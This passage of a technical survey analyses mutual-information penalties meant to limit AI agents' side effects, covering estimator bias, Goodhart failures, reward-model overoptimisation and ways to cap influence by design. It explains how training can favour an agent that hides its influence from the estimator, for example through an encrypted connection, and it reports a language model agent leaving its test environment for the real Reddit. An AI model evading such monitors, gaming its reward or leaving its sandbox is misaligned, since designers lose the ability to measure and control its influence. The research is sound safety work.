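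*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a closely related result about language models. Developers often train a model to earn a learned reward while penalizing its KL divergence from the original model. Suppose the new model produces some output with a small probability $\alpha$, and the original model produced it with a much smaller probability $q$. The divergence is then roughly $\alpha\ln(\alpha/q)$. If $\alpha$ is one in 100,000 and $q$ is one in 100 million, the divergence is about 0.00007 nats. But if the output earns a reward of a million, it raises the average reward by 10. The paper shows that when rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are not very rare, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily large average reward while its divergence approaches zero.

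They also show that light tails remove this loophole, because if extreme rewards are rare enough, a small divergence allows only a small increase in the average. The two reward models they examined appeared to be light-tailed. They searched for outputs with very high rewards, and using the best of these 1% of the time would have required a divergence of about 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

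The equivalent for a side-effects penalty is a physical limit on the damage an agent can do at once. If it can cut off at most 1,000 houses and does so once in 10,000 decisions, the average is 0.1 houses per decision. Amodei and colleagues note that capping the reward can also prevent strategies that rely on rare, enormous payoffs, but a cap wouldn't stop a cleaning robot from closing its eyes so that it sees no dirt.

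### Choosing the lowest of many noisy estimates

Random error can make the estimate too low even if the estimator is right on average. Designers usually train several versions of an agent, with different random seeds or settings, and choose among them. If they prefer the one with the lowest estimate, they tend to pick one whose estimate is too low by chance.

Let $m$ candidates all have the same true MI, $I$, and let each estimate have an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected value of the lowest estimate is

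$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_i \hat I_i\big]=I-c_m\sigma,$$

where $c_m$ is the expected maximum of $m$ standard normal variables. The last column uses a true MI of 1 nat and $\sigma = 0.3$.

| Candidates | $c_m$ | Expected lowest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.03 |

With a thousand candidates, the winner appears to have almost no influence, though it has exactly as much as the others.

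The candidates' true MIs will usually differ somewhat. Suppose they are also normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats. The lowest of 100 estimates is then about 0.79 nats below the average, but the chosen agent's true MI is only about 0.08 nats below it, and the rest of the drop is chance error in the estimate. In general, the share of the improvement that is real equals the variance of the true MIs divided by the total variance of the estimates, here $0.01/0.10$.

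Errors of this size are realistic. In Song and Ermon's test at 8 nats, SMILE with $\tau = 5$ had a variance of 0.31, so the lowest of 100 such estimates would be about 1.4 nats below their average. Foresti and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the scores for individual pairs, which vary so much that their average is also unreliable.

Gradient training is less vulnerable to this than a search over finished agents, because each update uses a new batch and random errors tend to cancel out. A designer can also check the selected agent by estimating its MI again with fresh data and a new critic. But this works only if the designer doesn't respond to a failed check by simply trying again. If an agent's true MI is 1 nat, the limit is 0.5 and $\sigma$ is 0.3, it passes a fresh check about 5% of the time. If the designer keeps training new agents with the same true MI until one passes, the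 chance of approving one within 20 attempts is about 62%, even though they are all over the limit.

### The case for trusting a low estimate

A defender of the penalty can reply that most of these failures happen at high MI, and that a penalty which works will keep the MI low, where lower bounds work best. If the true MI is 0.1 nats, the InfoNCE ceiling of 6.24 nats doesn't matter, and Song and Ermon's lower limit on the variance, $(e^I-1)/n$, is only $0.105/n$, compared with $16\text{ million}/n$ for the 20 crates. The agent also has little chance to exploit an outdated critic if training updates the critic in every round.

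The penalty may not need an exact MI estimate either. Chen, Sun and colleagues argue that to remove a dependence, it is enough to test whether any remains. Their method projects both variables onto random directions and looks for cubic functions of the projections that are strongly correlated. It finds the best functions by solving a matrix problem, so there is no neural critic to undertrain. *When Can You Trust Neural Critics?* (2026), which concerns MI estimates for protein language models, provides some support for using inexact estimates. In a test with 2,560 dimensions, the neural estimator correctly indicated when there was no dependence and ranked stronger dependences above weaker ones. A correct ranking would at least push an agent toward less influence.

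Designers can also check their estimates for bias. Abdelaleem and colleagues say that checks like their own are not widely adopted, so the poor record of some estimators may partly reflect careless use.

This argument works well for an agent that starts out doing very little and gains influence slowly, because the penalty can act well before the estimate reaches its ceiling. It is weaker for an agent that already has a lot of influence when the penalty begins, such as a pretrained model with access to many tools. That agent may start on the flat part of the InfoNCE curve, where the penalty gives it no incentive to reduce its MI.

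### From low MI to a low estimate, and back

The defence also relies on an inference that can fail. Even if every agent with low MI gets a low estimate, it doesn't follow that every agent with a low estimate has low MI. An estimator can be excellent on the first group and still give low estimates to some highly influential agents. Training looks for exactly those agents if influence helps them earn reward. Three policies show how this works with $\lambda = 0.1$:

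| Policy | Reward | True MI | Estimate | Reward after exact penalty | Reward after estimated penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Influential, plain connection | 1.3 | 5 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Influential, encrypted connection | 1.3 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 1.29 |

The estimator is accurate for the first two policies, so it would do well in most tests. Training would choose the careful policy under the exact penalty, but under the estimated penalty it chooses the policy that the estimator gets wrong.

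The evidence from fixed datasets is therefore less reassuring than it looks. In the 2,560-dimension test, the estimator ranked dependences correctly but substantially underestimated the moderate and strong ones. Abdelaleem and colleagues' method missed most of an MI of 2.77 nats when it was spread over 500 weak effects. Tests for independence can miss dependences too. Chen, Sun and colleagues' cubic functions can detect the light with two switches, but a cubic changes direction at most twice, so it can hardly follow a light that changes with each of 30 switches.

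### Whether retraining keeps up

The wiring example shows that retraining can remove an agent's incentive to exploit its critic, provided the critic keeps up with the policy. A strong critic may need many updates for each policy update, which slows training. Chen, Sun and colleagues warn that a weak critic may leave information behind. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, had already found that a critic trained in such a loop could score no better than chance while a new critic with the same design recovered some of the hidden information.

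Reinforcement learning from human feedback offers a more detailed comparison. Developers train a reward model to predict people's preferences, then train a language model to score highly on it. The language model often learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested whether repeated retraining prevents this. In each of four rounds with small language models, they collected new preferences on the latest model's answers, using a much larger reward model in place of human judges.

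Retraining made the reward models harder to exploit, and the answers improved as measured by the larger model. But for most methods the gains shrank after three rounds, and some exploitation remained after four rounds under every design tested. Training each reward model on the data from all rounds so far gave the best results.

An MI critic is harder to keep accurate for two reasons. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the larger model supplied correct labels in every round, whereas nobody can supply the true MI to train an MI critic. Preferences in that experiment also stayed the same from round to round, so old data remained useful. The dependence between an agent's actions and later outcomes can change with the policy, so old data are safe to reuse only for responses that the policy cannot change. If half the lamp data come from before the rewiring and half from after it, the best single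 model gives both lamp states a probability of one half, and vCLUB is zero for both policies.

Amodei and colleagues suggested a stronger checker, a second agent that searches for cases in which the first agent's reward is undeserved. With an MI penalty, this second agent might try unusual actions to find effects that ordinary behaviour rarely shows. They add that the checker would have to be more powerful than the agent it checks, "in a somewhat subtle sense". A critic that receives only the agent's own data lacks this advantage.

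### Tasks that need high mutual information

Some agents can't do their job with low MI, however well the penalty works. A courier robot might deliver parcels to 10,000 equally likely addresses and make a mistake 1% of the time. By Fano's inequality, which relates errors to information, the MI between its actions and the parcels' destinations must be at least

$$\ln 10{,}000-h(0.01)-0.01\ln 9{,}999=9.06\text{ nats}.$$

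This assumes that the designer doesn't count the requested address as part of the state $s$. If the address is part of $s$, a courier that always follows instructions has an MI of zero, and so does one that always knocks over a vase on the way. The measure can detect the effects of such predictable behaviour only by comparing deliveries across different requests, and then it also counts the courier's ordinary work as influence.

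The courier is therefore far from the low-MI conditions the defence depends on. With $K = 512$, its deliveries alone bring InfoNCE almost to its ceiling. If the courier also gained 10 nats of control over something else, the penalty would rise by at most about 0.01, instead of 1. A limit in nats would also fail, because it would have to be above 9 to allow the deliveries, and InfoNCE's ceiling is lower than that. The NWJ bound has no ceiling, but at 9.06 nats its variance with $n$ shuffled pairs is at least $8{,}600/n$, so even with a perfect critic it would take thousands of pairs to bring the standard deviation down to one nat.

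If the designer exempts the parcels' locations from the penalty, the courier's other effects may have a low MI, and the defence would apply to them again. Separating the task from its side effects is fairly easy for a courier. But when an agent writes software or runs a business, its task and side effects may both change the same files, accounts and people's plans.

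## Experiments on measuring influence and on minimizing estimated dependence

The experimental evidence on mutual information penalties is indirect. Some researchers have estimated how much influence an agent has, usually to help it gain more. Others have trained networks to minimize an estimated dependence, usually between a compressed version of some data and a fact that the compressed version should not reveal. Neither group ran a direct test, which would involve training an agent under a penalty on its own estimated influence and then measuring that influence in some other way.

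### Balancing a pendulum

A motorized pendulum is a good test for an empowerment estimator because we know the right answer from physics. Empowerment is highest when the pendulum is upright and still, since gravity then helps the motor move it to many other states. An agent that seeks empowerment should therefore swing the pendulum up and keep it there.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, used this test to compare a new estimator with earlier ones based on variational lower bounds. They describe the earlier estimators as often biased, unstable in training and in need of a lot of data. In a simpler environment, a ball in a box, all three methods brought the ball to the middle, where it can move freely in every direction. On the pendulum, only the new method worked consistently. Mohamed and Rezende's lower bound did not reproduce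 the true pattern of empowerment. A later bound by Karl and colleagues roughly reproduced it, but agents trained on that bound still failed to balance the pendulum reliably. This suggests that a roughly correct estimate may not be good enough for an agent to optimize.

The new method replaces the bound with a simple model of the environment:

$$S' = G(s)\,A + \eta.$$

Here $A$ is a whole sequence of actions, $\eta$ is Gaussian noise of a fixed size, and $G(s)$ is a matrix that a neural network learns by predicting where action sequences lead. A singular value decomposition splits this channel into separate directions. If $g_i$ is the squared singular value for direction $i$ and the noise has variance 1, the empowerment is

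$$\mathcal{E}(s)=\max_{p_i\ge 0,\ \sum_i p_i\le P}\ \frac12\sum_i\ln(1+g_i p_i),$$

where $P$ limits the total strength of the actions and $p_i$ is the part of it that goes into direction $i$. (Zhao and colleagues' formula has the singular values in place of their squares, apparently by mistake.) The best choice is $p_i=\max(w-1/g_i,\,0)$, with $w$ set so that the parts add up to $P$. For two directions with $g_1=4$ and $g_2=1$, and $P=1$, this gives $p_1=0.875$, $p_2=0.125$ and an empowerment of 0.81 nats.

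In four test environments, the estimate varied less across ten random seeds than the older ones did. But the older methods' outputs were on different scales, so Zhao and colleagues compared relative standard deviations and normalized maps of empowerment. Their results show that the estimate is high in the right places, but not that its value in nats is accurate. An agent can find the best state without accurate values, but a limit of 0.3 nats depends on them.

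The scale is a particular problem when the agent sees images. The method then uses an encoder to compress each image into a few coordinates and a decoder to reconstruct it. It worked well on a pendulum that the agent saw only as 64 by 64 pixel images. Suppose, however, that the encoder halves every coordinate and the decoder doubles it again. The reconstructions stay the same and the squared prediction error falls by three quarters, so the change improves the training objective. In the example above, $g_1$ and $g_2$ fall to 1 and 0.25, and the estimate drops from 0.81 to 0.35 nats, although the pendulum moves as before.

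For a safety penalty, this method has the advantage of estimating empowerment itself, not effective empowerment, so an agent can't lower the estimate just by behaving predictably. However, the network learns $G(s)$ from actions the agent has tried, and the model extrapolates linearly to all the others. That is reasonable for a slightly stronger push on a pendulum, but not for a button that cuts off power to a million houses, because an agent that has never pressed it has no data about the blackout.

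### Empowerment as the agent's own safety

Zhao and colleagues also ran an experiment on safety, but they rewarded empowerment instead of penalizing it. An agent had to reach a goal through one of two tunnels, a narrow one close to the goal or a wider one farther away. Its reward was

$$R = \mathbf{1}_{\text{goal}} + \beta\,\mathcal{E}(s),$$

which pays the agent for reaching the goal and for having empowerment on the way. As $\beta$ rose, the agent increasingly preferred the longer route through the wider tunnel. Their reasoning was that an agent with many options can usually avoid a bad outcome.

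Rifel (2025), in *Empowerment-Guided Safety for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, proposes a similar scheme for robots. It would penalize a robot for entering states with low empowerment, from which it might not recover. The proposal covers a pendulum and a robot arm that must avoid no-go zones, and gives expected rather than measured results.

A robot that keeps more options available is less likely to get stuck or fall over, but a side-effects penalty reduces its options. A designer who wanted both kinds of safety would have to separate the robot's control over its own body from its control over everything else. The tunnel experiment doesn't test that separation, because the agent could change only its own position.

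### Assistants that increase a person's influence

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* trains an assistant to increase a person's effective empowerment, using contrastive learning. One network, $\phi$, represents the current state together with the person's action $a^H$ and the assistant's action $a^R$. A second, $\phi'$, leaves out the person's action, and a third, $\psi$, represents a later state $s^+$. Two InfoNCE objectives teach the networks to match situations with the states that really followed. Subtracting one score from the other gives

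$$\phi(s,a^R,a^H)^\top\psi(s^+)-\phi'(s,a^R)^\top\psi(s^+)\approx\ln\frac{p(s^+\mid s,a^R,a^H)}{p(s^+\mid s,a^R)}+\text{constant}.$$

The average of the logarithm is the mutual information between the person's action and the later state. An assistant can ignore the constant, but a designer who wanted to enforce a limit in nats would have to account for it.

The main test was Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare meals in a shared kitchen. A program trained to imitate human players took the person's role. The table gives scores in three kitchens for the new method and three alternatives. AvE is an earlier empowerment method that measures how varied the final states are after random moves.

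| Kitchen | Contrastive method | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The contrastive method performed best in all three kitchens. AvE, which optimizes a poor measure of influence, did worse than a random assistant in all three and in the harder versions of a grid world with movable blocks.

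These scores are only indirect evidence that the contrastive estimate is accurate, since the experiments compare rewards, not estimates with true values. An assistant could help a player even if its estimate were wrong by a large factor. The paper also proves a link between empowerment and reward:

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}\le\frac{\beta}{e}\,J,$$

where $J$ is the person's average reward over many possible goals and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person chooses good actions. The proof assumes that the goals are spread evenly over the states and that the time horizon is long. Under those assumptions, a person with high empowerment can achieve a lot. The inequality doesn't work in reverse, so an agent with low $\mathcal{E}$ might still have a high $J$. A safety penalty would need the reverse.

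The paper says it would be trivial to change the sign so that an assistant minimizes someone's empowerment, and mentions handicapping political opponents as a possible misuse. The code change would be trivial, but the experimental evidence would not apply to minimization, because the assistant was trying to raise the estimate in every experiment.

### Estimating influence from an agent's text

Song and colleagues adapted this approach to language model agents, whose observations and actions are text. Their estimator, EELMA, uses a pretrained language model to turn each piece of text into a vector, which another network compresses to 32 numbers. It then learns two scores for later observations, one with the agent's action and one without, and averages the difference between them. Because both scores are learned, this average is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the MI.

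The leftover terms are also more harmful here than a constant would be. They can depend on the observation and the action, so they could make one action falsely look more influential than another. Song and colleagues write that these terms vanish as the number of wrong candidates in each batch grows. But the InfoNCE objective leaves such terms undetermined at every batch size, and the anchor correction fixes this flaw.

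To validate EELMA, they used two games with few enough states to estimate the MI by counting. One was a grid world with movable boxes, and the other was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves four disks between three rods. They also had a language model reword the observations, so that the same state had many different descriptions. The table shows the average estimates, converted to nats.

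| Method | Grid world | Tower of Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, fixed wording (the reference) | 0.093 | 0.204 |
| EELMA, fixed wording | 0.103 | 0.155 |
| Counting, varied wording | 0.008 | 0.057 |
| EELMA, varied wording | 0.107 | 0.017 |

EELMA did well in the grid world, where counting failed completely once the wording varied. Across individual states, its rank correlation with the reference was between 0.80 and 0.94 with fixed wording. In the Tower of Hanoi, its average estimate was about a quarter too low with fixed wording and more than 90% too low with varied wording. A separate table in the paper gives a typical error of only 0.088 nats per state for the Tower of Hanoi with varied wording, which is hard to reconcile with an average that is 0.187 nats too low.

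The MI in both games was far below any InfoNCE ceiling, so these errors occurred where a defender of the penalty would expect good estimates. In the Tower of Hanoi, rewording alone removed most of the estimated influence. An agent that writes some of the text it later observes might be able to produce the same effect.

Song and colleagues then tested whether EELMA tracks performance on WebArena, a set of realistic tasks on copies of websites. They compared GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B. On three of the four sites, the rank correlation between estimated empowerment and reward was 0.83 to 0.94. On the shopping site there was no clear relationship, perhaps because the tasks there depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigation. Pooling all 16 combinations of model and site gave a correlation of 0.39, compared with at most 0.16 for simpler measures such as the variety of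 states visited.

A measure of influence can correlate weakly with reward without being faulty. Qwen had high estimated empowerment on the Reddit tasks despite poor results, because in about 40% of its attempts it left the test environment and went to outside websites, mostly the real Reddit. Song and colleagues consider the estimate artificially inflated, but an estimate used in a side-effects penalty should detect an agent leaving its test environment.

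The estimates also varied with the random seed used to train the estimator. For GPT-4o-mini on Reddit, three seeds gave 0.25, 0.30 and 0.33 nats, so with a limit of 0.3 the same agent would pass twice and fail once.

In the experiment closest to a safety application, Song and colleagues changed the shopping site's administration page so that the agent had to find a username and password and enter them itself. GPT-4o with a short memory logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. The estimate averaged 0.186 nats for typing valid credentials and $-0.065$ for invalid ones. The true value is an average of KL divergences and can't be negative, so the second figure must include some error. But the estimator did identify the moment when the agent gained control of the site, even though it was given no information about the importance of passwords.

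These numbers would work less well as a penalty. At $\lambda = 2$, the agent would receive a penalty of 0.37 for gaining administrator access, half the penalty for using the faulty lamp switch, and a bonus of 0.13 for a failed login. GPT-4o also had no incentive to keep the estimate low, so the experiment shows that EELMA can help to monitor an agent that isn't trying to avoid detection. If the estimate were used as a penalty, the estimator would have to stay accurate as the policy changed, and training it took about four hours on a single high-end graphics processor.

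### Removing information from representations

Most experiments that minimize an estimated dependence come from work on fairness and privacy. In an early study by Elazar and Goldberg, a new critic recovered demographic attributes that the training critic had missed. Chen and colleagues, in *Scalable Infomin Learning*, cite five more studies in which this kind of training did not reliably remove the information, and they ran their own direct comparison.

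They trained networks to produce a representation of some data that was useful for a task but contained no information about a particular fact. During training, they estimated the remaining dependence with four methods. Two used a neural network as an adversary, one to find correlated functions of the representation and the fact, and the other, a close relative of MINE, to distinguish real pairs from shuffled ones. The other two were vCLUB and their own test on random slices. Afterwards they trained new networks to find the strongest remaining correlation, where 0 means independence and 1 means that some function of the representation fully determines some function of the fact.

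| Data and fact to remove | No removal | Correlation adversary | Classifier adversary | vCLUB | Random slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US census tracts, share of women | 0.92 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Adult income data, race | 0.94 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Drawings of shapes, type of shape | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Photographs of faces, expression | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

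All the methods removed much of the dependence, but only random slices removed nearly all of it. For the drawings, a new classifier identified the shape 54–55% of the time after adversarial training, 48% after vCLUB, and 32% after training with random slices. Guessing would give 33%.

The comparison gave every method roughly the same training time per round, about a tenth of a second on the census data, which put the adversaries at a disadvantage. In a separate test of how well each method detects dependence, the adversaries trained for 14 and 30 seconds and the slice method for 0.14, and the adversary trained for 30 seconds did best. The main experiment therefore shows what happens when an adversary doesn't get enough training. An agent's designer would face the same pressure to keep training short.

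Random slices work because of a theorem about projections. Let $Z$ be the representation and $T$ the fact, both written as vectors. They are independent exactly when

$$\sup_{h,\,g,\,\theta,\,\varphi}\ \rho\big(h(\theta^\top Z),\,g(\varphi^\top T)\big)=0,$$

where $\theta$ and $\varphi$ are directions, $h$ and $g$ are any functions of a single number, and $\rho$ is the ordinary correlation. The theorem considers every direction and every function. The algorithm uses 200 random directions and cubic functions, and draws new directions for each batch. This was enough for race or a facial expression, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it is enough in general.

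The slice method is also less suited to an agent, which needs some influence to do its job. The method can show whether any dependence remains, but not how much. The correlation reaches 1 once the agent completely controls a single lamp, and it stays at 1 if the agent also takes over the power grid.

### What CLUB's own experiments measured

Cheng and colleagues also tested CLUB by minimizing it, but they measured classifier performance rather than the remaining MI. In one experiment, a network compressed images of handwritten digits into a code meant to keep the digit's identity and discard everything else. The error rate was 1.12% with CLUB, 1.10% with vCLUB and between 1.17% and 1.29% with the three lower bounds. The test set has 10,000 images, so the difference between CLUB and vCLUB amounts to two images.

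vCLUB did slightly better than CLUB, although it had to learn the conditional distribution and CLUB used the exact one. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the extra randomness helped the classifier generalize. If errors in the estimate can improve the score, a good score isn't evidence that the estimate is accurate.

A second experiment trained a classifier on ordinary digits and tested it on digits with coloured backgrounds. To help it adapt, Cheng and colleagues split the representation into content and style parts and minimized the estimated MI between them. Accuracy rose from 59.9% without adaptation to 93.7% with vCLUB, an upper bound. The lower bounds gave 83.3–88.4%, and the other two upper bounds gave about 76%. In theory an upper bound is the right thing to minimize, but the experiment used learned versions, which are not guaranteed to be upper bounds.

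Chen and colleagues later ran nearly the same experiment and measured the dependence that remained. With a vCLUB term in the training objective to reduce dependence, accuracy was 93.8%, almost identical to the original result. But the correlation between content and style was still 0.49, compared with 0.86 when nothing was done to reduce it and 0.06 with random slices. On a harder pair of datasets, with photographs of animals and vehicles, vCLUB raised accuracy from 75.9% to 78.5% but lowered the correlation only from 0.43 to 0.42.

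A designer could easily make the same mistake by seeing an agent do its job and break fewer vases under an MI penalty, and concluding that its influence has fallen. The penalty may have changed the agent's behaviour in some other way.

These experiments were easier than training an agent in several ways. The data stayed the same and only the representation changed, whereas an agent's policy also changes which situations it encounters. The researchers knew which fact they wanted to remove and had a correct label for every example. They could also calculate how each small change to the network would affect the estimate. This is usually impossible for an agent, whose actions affect outcomes through the outside world, so it has to learn by trial and error. Failures under the easier conditions are therefore a bad sign for agent training. The success of random slices is encouraging, but it is weaker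 evidence about how they would perform under the harder conditions.

### Underestimated costs in constrained reinforcement learning

Constrained reinforcement learning does involve agents that act. Such an agent maximizes its reward while keeping its expected total cost below a limit, and a neural network called the cost critic predicts future costs. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* that this critic usually underestimates costs, for the same reason that the lowest of many noisy MI estimates tends to be too low. When the agent is over its limit, training moves it towards the actions with the lowest predicted cost.

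The error can also accumulate, because the critic learns each prediction partly from its own prediction for the next step. Suppose every action costs 1 per step and the agent discounts future costs by 10% per step, so the true total is 10. There are three actions, and each prediction has a fresh, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.3. The lowest of the three predictions is about 0.25 too low on average. Over many steps, this error brings the predicted total down to about 7.7. If the limit is 8, the agent appears to be within it even though its true total is 10.

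Gao and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice with two established training methods, CPO and PID Lagrangian. They compared the critic's predictions with the actual costs, averaged over 1,000 episodes with the current policy. The predictions were consistently and significantly too low in all the environments tested.

This is the best evidence that selection on noise affects agents during training, not just when a designer picks the best of several finished agents. But it doesn't isolate selection on noise as the cause. A critic that lags behind a policy whose costs are rising would also predict costs that are too low, and comparing predicted with actual costs doesn't distinguish the two causes. Both would also affect an MI penalty.

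Their remedy, MICE, keeps a memory of states in which the agent incurred costs and adds an extra cost to similar states. It raises the extra cost when the critic has been underestimating costs and lowers it when the critic has been overestimating them. Gao and colleagues report far fewer violations of the limit, with task performance comparable to that of other methods.

The remedy depends on knowing the actual costs. The environment returns a cost at every step, so anyone can add up an episode's costs and compare the total with the prediction. Mutual information can't be checked this way, because it isn't measured during an episode. Running another thousand episodes would average out the random noise in $\hat I$, but it wouldn't correct for an effect that the critic can't detect.

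## Conditions under which a penalty can be trusted

In some settings, a designer can bound the MI without a trained critic, or can test a critic enough to have some confidence in it. Either approach usually makes the agent less capable or limits the penalty to fewer kinds of influence.

### Penalizing what a policy takes in

A designer can reliably penalize what a policy takes in from its surroundings. Let $I(S;A)$ be the MI between the state and the action, and let $p(a)$ be how often the agent takes each action overall. For any probability distribution $r(a)$ over actions,

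$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi(a\mid s)\,\|\,r(a))\big] = I(S;A) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p(a)\,\|\,r(a)) \ge I(S;A).$$

This is the variational marginal bound again, with the policy as the known distribution. The designer also chooses $r$, so the only unknown is which states the agent visits.

Here, even a finite sample gives a high-confidence upper bound on $I(S;A)$, whatever the distribution of states. Suppose there are four actions and the designer fixes a distribution $r$ that gives each of them a probability of at least 5%. The policy's divergence from $r$ in any state is then at most $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$ nats. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average divergence over 10,000 independently sampled states, plus 0.05 nats, is above $I(S;A)$ with 99% confidence.

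Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents under this kind of penalty to model how people decide with limited attention. At each step they subtracted

$$\beta\big(\ln\pi(a\mid s)-\ln r(a)\big)$$

from the reward, with a running average of the agent's past actions as $r$. If the average lags behind the agent's behaviour, the bound gets looser but stays valid. However, their algorithm adds the current action to the average before it computes the deduction, which makes the deduction slightly too small. With four equally common actions and an update rate of 1%, the error is $\ln(0.2575/0.25) = 0.03$ nats. Computing the deduction first would fix this.

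In two grid worlds, one with holes and one with a cliff, agents earned less reward as the penalty weight $\beta$ rose. When the map changed every 100 episodes, the rewards of strongly penalized agents fell less at each change but ended up lower.

An agent can have a low $I(S;A)$ and still have a large influence. For example, an agent that always presses the same button has zero $I(S;A)$, whatever the button does. The penalty could also make side effects worse, because an agent has to notice a vase to avoid it. Wu and Sims' agents still used information about their position near the holes and the cliff, where mistakes reduced their reward. But if breaking the vase doesn't reduce reward, the penalty gives the agent a reason to ignore the vase.

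The matching bound on influence requires the environment's response instead of the policy. If the designer computes the bound in a simulator, whether it holds outside the simulator depends on the simulator's accuracy.

### Capping influence by construction

A designer can also limit what the agent is able to transmit. If a customer service agent has to choose one of 16 prepared replies, then

$$I(A;S') \le H(A) \le \ln 16 = 2.77 \text{ nats}$$

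per reply, however the customers respond.

For continuous actions, random noise has a similar effect. Suppose a robot's action $A$ consists of 20 numbers, and its hardware adds independent Gaussian noise $N$ before anything moves. The designer limits the average square of each number to $P$ and sets the variance of the noise to $P$ as well, a signal-to-noise ratio of 1. Everything that happens afterwards depends on $A$ only through $A+N$, so

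$$I(A;S') \le I(A;A+N) \le \frac{20}{2}\ln\Big(1+\frac{P}{P}\Big) = 10\ln 2 = 6.93 \text{ nats}.$$

The first inequality is the data-processing rule, and the second follows from the capacity of a Gaussian channel. *Curse of Slicing* (Semenenko, Butakov and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of channel as a test case and notes that independent Gaussian signals transmit the most information through it.

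This cap holds for every policy, so training can't produce one that exceeds it. It also covers everything downstream, including files, cameras and other people's decisions, without the designer having to model any of it.

Capping the MI with noise makes the robot less precise. For a robot sliding 20 crates, a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 lowers the correlation between intended and actual positions from 0.9 to 0.71. The cap also applies to each step separately, so 1,000 steps allow up to 6,930 nats. To keep the whole episode below 6.93 nats, the noise would need a standard deviation about 38 times that of the intended movements, which would make the robot useless. Noise that large would also break vases, and these breakages would add nothing to the MI because nobody chose them.

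The proof assumes the agent has no other way to affect the world. If the agent can choose to act at any of 1,000 moments, its timing can carry another 6.91 nats. If it can read the noise generator's next output, it can subtract the noise in advance, and the cap no longer applies.

Neither a small set of actions nor added noise limits how much harm an action can do. The 6.93 nats are enough for ten yes-or-no choices, and each choice could cut power to a million houses.

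### A few named outcomes

If the designer cares about a few specific outcomes, counting can replace the critic. Let $Y$ be a yes-or-no label, such as whether a blackout occurred. Whatever the agent does, and however complicated its actions are,

$$I(A;Y) \le H(Y).$$

Suppose the designer runs a fixed policy for 1,000 independent episodes and sees no blackout. With 99% confidence, the probability of a blackout is below 0.46%, so $H(Y)$ and the MI are below 0.029 nats. The bound extends to several labels because their joint entropy is at most the sum of their separate entropies. If none of 20 labels is triggered in 1,000 episodes, the MI between the agent's actions and all 20 together is below 0.89 nats with 99% confidence. The bound holds even with encryption or effects that depend on combinations, because computing it doesn't require finding the pattern that links actions to outcomes.

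The bound is only useful for labels that rarely vary. If storms cut the power on half of all days, $H(Y)$ is 0.693 nats even for an agent that does nothing, but $H(Y)$ is zero for an agent that causes a blackout in every episode. Once the designer has named blackouts as the harm, penalizing their frequency directly makes more sense. MI is more useful when the agent should stay neutral, for example by not pushing a price up or down.

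The designer also has to be able to observe the label. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, used MI to check this on a robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to keep it below 72°C. They used the Barber–Agakov bound to estimate the MI between a camera image and the label "overheated", on recordings the image encoder had not been trained on. The estimated MI was 22% of the label's entropy for colour images and 80% for infrared images. Accuracy differed less between the two cameras, at 87% for colour and 97% for infrared.

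A safety controller that used only colour images failed to lift the pan in time in 17 of 20 trials, while one that also used infrared images succeeded every time. The MI percentages are less certain, because the evaluation used only four of the 40 wax recordings and the 22% is a lower bound from a simple linear classifier. A better classifier might extract more.

In a second task, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. The colour camera could recognize a spill once it happened, capturing 96% of the entropy of the spill label. But for more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill, a model using only that camera had predicted a spill probability below 20%. Kim and colleagues therefore treat recognizing a failure and predicting one as separate problems. A penalty that relies on a model's predictions requires solving both.

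### Influence through a few factors

When the designer can't name the outcomes, a neural estimator works best if the agent affects the world through a few underlying factors. Its estimates can then be accurate even with hundreds of measured variables. But the number of factors may change during training, so the designer has to keep checking it.

One way to check the estimate is to vary how many numbers the critic keeps for each action and outcome. The estimated MI should stop rising once the critic keeps enough of them. *Mutual information and task-relevant latent dimensionality* (2026) tested this on data with four hidden factors. When the critic compared the compressed inputs with a simple product, the estimate levelled off at five numbers. With a hybrid critic, which allows a more flexible comparison, it levelled off at the correct four. The hybrid critic also found the right number on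 data arranged in clusters. Noise lowered the estimated MI but didn't change where it levelled off.

A designer could repeat this test at intervals during training. If the number of factors rises from 10 to 100 while the MI stays the same, Abdelaleem and colleagues' scaling rule implies that detecting the dependence takes about 100 times as many samples. The designer could then pause training until there are enough data.

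The test can mislead when the agent has many weak effects. With too few samples, the estimate stays close to zero however many numbers the critic keeps, which looks the same as an estimate that levels off immediately. The study of hidden factors avoided this problem by using practically unlimited data.

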